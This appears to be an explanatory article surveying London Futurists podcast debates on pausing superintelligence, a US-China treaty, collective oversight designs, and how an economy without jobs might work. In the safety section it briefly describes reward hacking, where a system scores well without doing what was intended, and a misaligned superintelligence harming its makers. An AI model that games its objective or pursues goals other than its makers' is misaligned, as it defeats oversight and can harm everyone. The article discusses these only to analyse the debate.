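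On enforcement, the hosts pointed out that nuclear weapons had spread despite treaties, and that AI is harder to detect. Barten considered nuclear treaties a relative success, because there had been no nuclear war in 70 years. One host called the absence of war a "miracle", citing at least six near misses, and added that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, gets cheaper every year.

Barten agreed that governments probably could not stop someone from building an AI on a home computer, and he was sceptical of universal surveillance, an option the philosopher Nick Bostrom has explored. He would instead regulate the supply chain, including chip factories, makers of chip-printing machines, and the one German company that can produce the mirrors those machines need. These are large, rare and easy to find. Like Wood's pause, such regulation would work only until computing power became cheap enough.

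Barten thinks low public awareness is a large part of the problem, because politicians tell him they would like to regulate AI but can't persuade their voters to support it. Without mentioning AI, his group asks people to suppose that humanity dies out within a century and to name the three most likely causes. In three successive surveys, 7%, 5% and then about 18% named AI or something similar.

### What about China?

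Any proposal to slow AI down meets the objection that China would carry on and overtake the West. The hosts discussed this objection with Kayla Blomquist in the episode *The puzzle pieces*. Blomquist directs the Oxford China Policy Lab and used to work on technology policy as an American diplomat in China. The episode's reading list includes a report that China wants to lead the world on AI regulation, an article on China's proposal for a global AI organisation, and two draft treaties to prevent superintelligence.

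This material is reasonable evidence against the view that China will refuse to negotiate, but much weaker evidence that China would stop, because a country can want both to write the rules and to win the race. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin goes further and calls the belief that China won't slow down if America does "complete BS".

Another possible answer is that nobody would benefit from winning the race. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a speaker argues that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, but a misaligned superintelligence would kill its makers along with everyone else. If both governments believed this, neither would have a reason to race. But a government that disagreed with Soares and expected to solve alignment would still see an enormous advantage in building superintelligence first.

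Barten's treaty addresses a different part of the problem, where each country would stop if it were sure the other would too. That requires inspections both sides trust and a willingness to cooperate. Barten admitted in May 2025 that relations between the US and China made cooperation difficult. Blomquist's episode weakens the objection, but it remains the biggest practical obstacle to a pause.

### Can it be built safely?

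In the London Futurists episode *Safe superintelligence via a community*, former IBM scientist Craig Kaplan proposed building superintelligence from many AIs and people working together instead of one giant model. The members would bring different values and could check one another's work, so a single mistaken goal would be less likely to control the whole system. Kaplan's company PredictWallStreet similarly combined many people's predictions about shares and improved the results of leading hedge funds.

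A crowd is often more accurate than its members because their mistakes cancel out, but only to the extent that the mistakes differ. If the errors are independent, averaging 100 equally good guesses cuts the variance (a measure of how widely the errors spread) to a hundredth of a single guess's variance. If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.5, the variance never falls below half that of a single guess, however many people join. AIs that learned from similar data, or are copies of a few companies' models, are likely to make many of the same mistakes, including mistakes about what people value.

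The plan's main weakness is that people are slow. A system that needs human approval for every important step will be slower than a rival that doesn't. If humans approve only a few steps, the AIs will do most of the thinking and the humans may have little control over the result. Kaplan's design could still be useful before AIs greatly outperform people, while humans can follow and correct what the community is doing.

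### Who disagrees?

Francesca Rossi of IBM starts from the harms of existing systems, such as bias, loss of privacy and false information. In his account of her 2023 interview, Chace writes that she hopes progress on these problems will teach researchers lessons about aligning far more powerful AI. Her hope implies that the two fields can share methods, but not that present methods will be enough. Soares's argument suggests they might fall short because training a chatbot to give less biased answers changes its behaviour without showing what motivates it.

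Rossi's own research might help more. She works on combining neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with symbolic AI, which reasons by explicit rules. People can inspect such rules more easily than the billions of numbers in a neural network. She also doubts that more data and computing power alone will close the gap between machines and humans, and warns experts not to talk about AI as if it understood the world.

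Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, came on the podcast in April 2023, shortly after a letter from the Future of Life Institute had called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI. He rejected the proposal outright. Chace reports in *Pedro Domingos* that Domingos found the letter's alarm completely out of proportion to the abilities of existing systems. He also thought it absurd to expect experts and regulators to make AI safe in six months when they had failed for decades to agree on how to regulate the internet.

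Domingos estimated that AGI would arrive in "a hundred years – give or take an order of magnitude", or between ten and a thousand years. He said the chance of it arriving within ten years was about the same as that of being struck by lightning. AI has since advanced far faster than this comparison suggests. He accepted that some researchers should study the existential risk, but thought AGI might be so different from existing AI that their work would be useless.

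He was more worried about "stupid" AI making bad decisions about loans and prison sentences, and about criminals and hostile governments using AI. His answer to both was better AI. He argued that pausing the responsible developers would be like forbidding improvements to police cars while criminals' cars kept getting faster. This is a good argument against a pause that only responsible developers obey, but Barten's treaty is meant to avoid that situation.

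Domingos also thinks humans will keep control of advanced AI because they write its objective function, the formula that defines what it should achieve, and can then check its results. He says "solving AI problems is exponentially hard, but checking the solutions is easy". This is true of a sudoku, which takes much longer to solve than to check, but less so of an economic plan, because a checker would have to predict its consequences.

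McKee illustrates the difficulty with an example of reward hacking, in which a system earns a good score without doing what its makers intended. Someone short of time before a party may stuff the mess into a closet, and a guest will think the room is tidy. Soares raises a more fundamental objection, that people write the training formula but not the motives the AI develops as a result.

Domingos later returned to the podcast to discuss his novel *2040: A Silicon Valley Satire*. He had not softened his views, and argued for faster AI development in *AI should NOT be regulated at all!*, a 2024 interview on the MLST podcast.

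### The balance of views

A sample of ten guests gives a rough idea of the balance of opinion. Seven treat superintelligence as a serious danger: Soares, McKee, Miotti, Barten, Elmore, Kaplan and Connor Leahy, whose company Conjecture works on alignment. Soares, Miotti, Barten and Elmore also want binding limits on development. Blomquist discussed the rivalry between the US and China, and Rossi concentrated on present harms. Only Domingos, whom the hosts invited twice, argued at length that the fear of AGI is misplaced.

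None of these ten guests worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, so nobody spoke for the companies that are trying to build superintelligence despite considering it dangerous. Nobody spoke for China's government or its AI developers either, though most of the proposed limits would need their cooperation.

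## What does the podcast say about an economy without jobs?

Chace expects AI to leave most people unable to earn a living within a few decades, and much of the podcast in 2026 has been about what could replace wages. Its guests agree more on the problem than on the solution. Some would tax automation, and others would spread ownership of capital. Chace would speed up automation until a good life costs very little.

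The hosts do not always set the same threshold for the economic singularity. In *Disbelieve accept resist steer simplify or enhance* (2024), Wood requires only that most people cannot earn enough from paid work, whereas the 2026 notes in London Futurists refer to "full automation". Wood's version could happen while jobs were still plentiful, if most of them paid badly.

### Chace's argument

In *The Economic Singularity*, an article introducing his book, Chace (2016) pointed out that machines already recognised faces better than people and were catching up in understanding speech. Most people in rich countries work in service jobs that depend on such abilities. Economists often reply that people will keep the work that needs creativity and empathy. Chace answered that most jobs need little creativity, that machines can combine ideas in new ways without being conscious, and that they can fake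 empathy well enough for many purposes. Ten years later, chatbots do both, which supports this part of his argument.

Chace then has to show that new jobs will not replace the old ones, although they always have so far. Automation makes the economy richer, which raises demand and creates work elsewhere. In *The substitutive effect*, Chace accepts this and admits that he underestimated the effect when he first wrote about the subject in 1980. But he thinks it lasts only while people can do something that machines cannot. He cites horses as a precedent, since America had 22 million working horses in 1915 and has two million horses today.

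Chace also says that 80% of today's American job categories existed in 1900, and that 90% of workers are in jobs that existed then. He concludes that the economy creates few new kinds of work. But millions of people left farming over that period, and most of their descendants found work in occupations that already existed. So employment can recover without new kinds of job, as long as machines don't take over too many of the old ones. The horse comparison has the same weakness, because horses had no other work to move to, and people will be in that position only if machines can do the other work too. Both examples depend on the claim about what machines will be able to do, and add little support of their own.

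*On Economic Singularity*, a review of the book on the blog Overcoming Bias, challenges that claim. It objects that Chace's main evidence is a run of impressive recent advances, and that people cited similar advances in every earlier automation boom. Chace answers that computing power grows exponentially, although he concedes that AI's usefulness does not rise in proportion to it.

If he is right on both points, most people will need an income from somewhere other than work.

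### Why a basic income would not be enough

A universal basic income (UBI) is the best-known proposal, but Chace thinks that any plausible level of spending would leave its recipients poor. A generous UBI would require very high taxes on the people who own the machines, and they would move abroad to avoid them or stop working.

So Chace wants to make a good life cheap enough that the transfers are small. He calls the result "fully automated luxury capitalism", a reply to the left-wing idea of fully automated luxury communism. Most people would have no job but would live comfortably. Markets would stay, because some goods would still be scarce and Chace thinks markets allocate them best. To bring prices down, companies would take people out of production, run on very cheap energy and use AI to waste as little material as possible. His model is music, because twenty years before he wrote, even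 a rich person couldn't listen to whatever song they wanted on demand, and now a subscription costs about $10 a month.

Houses are a harder case because they can't be copied the way songs can. The writer David Shapiro told the hosts that labour makes up about a third of the cost of building a house. Free robot labour would therefore cut construction costs by about a third, plus any savings on materials from automation. It would not make land cheaper, and Chace expects beachfront property to stay scarce.

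In *Two Singularities*, Chace (2015) also feared a world where most people live on state handouts while a small minority owns most of the wealth and does all the economic activity. That minority would be tempted to separate itself from everyone else, "not just economically, but cognitively and physically too". In his 2025 conversation with Shapiro, he accepted that inequality might become much greater, and hoped people would not mind much if they all lived well. Low prices would deal with poverty but would not reduce the power of the owners, which used to worry Chace and still worries Wood.

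### Owning capital, or being valued

Shapiro would prefer people to live on income from capital. In London Futurists' *Post-labour economics, with David Shapiro* (2025), he said that machines replace people once they are better, faster, cheaper and safer, and agreed that 90% of people might be unemployable by about 2035. The value of labour would then fall to roughly zero, and only people who owned something productive would have a place in the economy. At present most people cannot invest in their local bakery, solar farm or data centre. Shapiro thinks blockchains, shared digital records that no single party controls, could let them buy and jointly manage small stakes in such assets. In the meantime, governments would redistribute money, which he compared to alimony after a divorce between business and labour.

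Chace replied that capital tends to collect in a few hands. He argued that Marx's predicted revolution never came to the West because most people had a decent income even though they owned little. If wages disappear, that protection goes too, so some redistribution will have to be permanent. His objection is strong because a new market in small stakes helps people who have money to invest, and someone who has just lost their wages usually does not. Shapiro acknowledged that he had not yet worked out what market could replace the labour market.

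Jeff LaPorte, a Canadian software engineer, came on the podcast to discuss a society in which humans have "zero economic value". His proposal, HumaneRank, echoes PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages. London Futurists included PageRank in the episode's reading. PageRank scores a page by the links it receives, giving more weight to links from high-scoring pages. Applied to people, this method would base a person's share on how much others valued them, giving more weight to the opinions of people who were highly valued themselves.

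That would reward kindness or good company, which markets often do not pay for. It could also reproduce the inequality it was meant to replace, because attention tends to go to people who already have it. The reading list included "Nosedive", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which people constantly rate one another and a low score ruins a woman's life. Lonely or disliked people would still need a guaranteed minimum.

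### The 2026 investigation

Ben Luong, the guest in June 2026, is more certain than Chace. In his essays, *The Discontinuity Thesis*, he argues that the automation of mental work will end the central role of wages "sooner or later". According to London Futurists, he rejects each of the arguments that most people will keep earning good money from such work. He also published an appendix on what would refute him, which few forecasters do, but his prediction is hard to refute because it has no date. A month earlier, Ted Shelton, a technology executive, made a related case. London Futurists noted that capitalism has outlived many predictions of its collapse, but Shelton thinks automation will upset the balance between capital and labour on which it has depended.

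Neither argument explains why companies would keep cutting jobs if doing so lost them customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas offer an explanation in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), which they discussed on the podcast that spring. When a company replaces a worker with AI, it keeps all the savings. The worker then spends less, but most of that lost spending would have gone to other companies. Each company therefore ignores most of the damage it does, and companies automate more than is good for them as a group.

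We can work through their model with seven identical companies, using the values from one of their illustrations and setting the wage at £100.

1. AI does a task for £30, so automating it saves £70.
2. A displaced worker replaces 30% of the lost wage from other sources and is £70 worse off. Workers spend half their income on this industry's products, so its sales fall by £35.
3. The seven companies share that loss equally, at £5 each.
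4. Some tasks are harder to automate than others. The extra cost of fitting AI into the work rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to £100 for the hardest.
5. A company acting alone keeps going until the extra cost reaches £65, which is the £70 saving minus its own £5 loss. It automates 65% of its tasks.
6. If the seven decided together, they would count the full £35 and stop at 35%.

| | Tasks automated | Workers' average income per task | Change in profit per task |
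|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0% | £100 | none |
| Companies decide together | 35% | £75.50 | +£6.13 |
| Each decides alone | 65% | £54.50 | +£1.63 |

Workers and owners are both worse off in the last row than in the one above it. But an agreement to stop at 35% would be hard to keep. A company that broke it and went to 65% would gain £4.50 per task, while the other six would lose £9 between them.

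According to the podcast's notes, competitors would put out of business any company that refused to automate. In the basic model, companies over-automate even without that threat. A company that holds back gives up the whole saving but avoids only a seventh of the lost sales. With more companies, that share is smaller and the trap is worse. A monopolist would bear the full loss, so it would not over-automate.

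A UBI would leave automation at 65%, because it would add the same amount to a company's sales whatever the company did. A tax on profits would not change the most profitable choice either. But a tax of £30 on each automated task, equal to the damage the task does to other companies, would bring automation down to 35%. Payments only to people who had lost their jobs would also help. If workers recovered 60% of their lost wages instead of 30%, the excess automation would shrink from 30 percentage points to about 17.

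Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say their result does not cover every kind of UBI. A basic income could still keep people out of poverty, which is its main purpose. The result also depends on what happens to displaced workers. If they moved into better-paid jobs, companies would automate too little, and governments should subsidise automation. In past waves of layoffs, though, workers have suffered large and lasting losses of income.

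Chace opposes robot taxes because they would discourage innovation and because nobody can say what counts as one robot when most automation is software. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think tax officials could estimate automation from payroll and purchasing records. Chace also objects that a company that replaced half its staff would pay the tax, while a start-up that had used machines from the beginning would not. This objection is harder to answer, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model doesn't address it because every company in the model starts with a full human workforce.

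The paper does not rule out Chace's cheap abundance. It measures gains and losses in money, and concedes that this understates the benefit to consumers if more productive AI lowers prices. Chace wants those lower prices quickly, whereas the tax would delay some of them to protect wages and profits during the transition.

### Who would pay?

Oliver Ritchie, who spent more than six years at the British Treasury and now works for the Future of Life Institute, has asked whether governments could afford to support displaced workers. Governments would lose revenue just as more people needed help, because rich countries rely mainly on taxing income from work (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026).

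Suppose a country earns £100 billion, of which £60 billion is wages taxed at 30% and £40 billion is income from capital taxed at 15%. The government collects £24 billion in tax. If wages fall to £30 billion and capital income rises to £70 billion, revenue drops to £19.5 billion, although total income is unchanged. The economy would have to grow by 23% to restore the lost revenue, before the government paid for any extra support. These tax rates are invented, but the problem arises wherever capital is taxed more lightly than work. The economist Kenneth Rogoff calls it dangerously optimistic to expect AI to rescue government finances.

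The obvious remedy is to tax capital more, but that again raises Chace's worry that rich people will leave. This worry explains why the reading London Futurists listed for Ritchie's episode included a proposal for the G20 countries to coordinate wealth taxes. Adrian Brown, who had opened the series in April, represents the Windfall Trust, which prepares policies for disruption to jobs, incomes and public finances. Its policy atlas includes universal basic capital, which would give everyone a stake in productive assets. Unlike Shapiro's plan, this would let people become owners without savings, though somebody would have to pay for the assets or give them up.

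Steve Keen, the guest in September, has long argued that mainstream economics is badly wrong, and he warned of the danger before the 2008 financial crisis. The reading in London Futurists included a Bank of England explanation of how money is created and a webinar on paying a basic income with new money. Commercial banks create money when they lend, but Keen and many other critics complain that mainstream models leave out banks and private debt, and the layoff model leaves them out too. Where many people have mortgages, some laid-off workers would default as well as spend less, so a slow loss of demand could become a banking crisis.

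Paying a basic income with newly created money would avoid the need to collect taxes first. It would cause inflation if spending grew faster than the supply of goods. It would therefore work best if automation had already made goods plentiful, though it would not change who owned the machines.

### The case for continued work

Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist who wrote *How Progress Ends*, doubts that technological progress will continue automatically. He argues that societies need freedom to explore new ideas and strong organisations to spread them, and that they stagnate when their institutions don't adapt. If that happened with AI, people would keep their jobs for longer, but the abundance Chace describes would also come later.

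In the episode with Shapiro, one host said he had expected self-driving cars to spread quickly and alert everyone to the threat to jobs, and that they had done neither. Shapiro blamed the need for laws and public approval, and estimated that a new technology usually takes one or two decades to become fully established. Ewan McMillan, who builds AI systems for companies, discussed "AI overhang" in August. The phrase generally means the gap between what AI can already do and what organisations have put to use. A large gap could protect jobs for years and then close quickly.

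Other economists expect work to survive even if AI keeps improving. Paul Krugman warns against predicting total employment from job losses in particular industries. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* argues that abundance would change what is scarce rather than end scarcity, and that future jobs depend on what becomes scarce. One candidate is the human touch, and Shapiro thinks people will still choose a coffee shop where they can talk to a person. The hosts doubted that such work would support many people, because podcasting, music and books already pay a few stars very well and almost everyone else nothing.

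Economic theory partly supports Chace. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), labour's share of income falls towards zero in every standard model if automation goes far enough. But workers could still be well paid. If their share fell from 60% to 6% while the economy grew twentyfold, their total pay would double. Much would depend on whether people spent their new wealth on one another's services, and on whether anyone outside a small group of owners had new wealth to spend.

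### Is it happening yet?

The clearest signs so far come from particular kinds of job. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026 and said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. More than 100,000 technology workers lost their jobs in 2025, and AI was named as a main cause in over half the cases. But a company that has hired too many people may prefer to blame AI. Better evidence comes from research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, which found early signs that AI was affecting entry-level workers most.

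The paper also cites an estimate that language models could affect some tasks in the jobs of around 80% of American workers. That measures how many jobs AI could change, and a job can lose several tasks without disappearing. More worryingly, David Autor and colleagues found that automation has displaced workers faster over the last forty years or so, and that new work has sometimes appeared too slowly to make up for it. This weakens the assumption that new jobs will appear in time, but the trend began long before modern AI.

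Chace's thesis requires a lasting fall in the number of people who can support themselves by working, while output continues to grow. High productivity with nearly everyone employed would fit the economists' view better than his. A fall in labour's share of income would be ambiguous, because profits can grow faster than wages without anyone losing a job. In 2015, Chace expected mass technological unemployment within three decades, or by about 2045. Shapiro's deadline of about 2035 will be the first real test.
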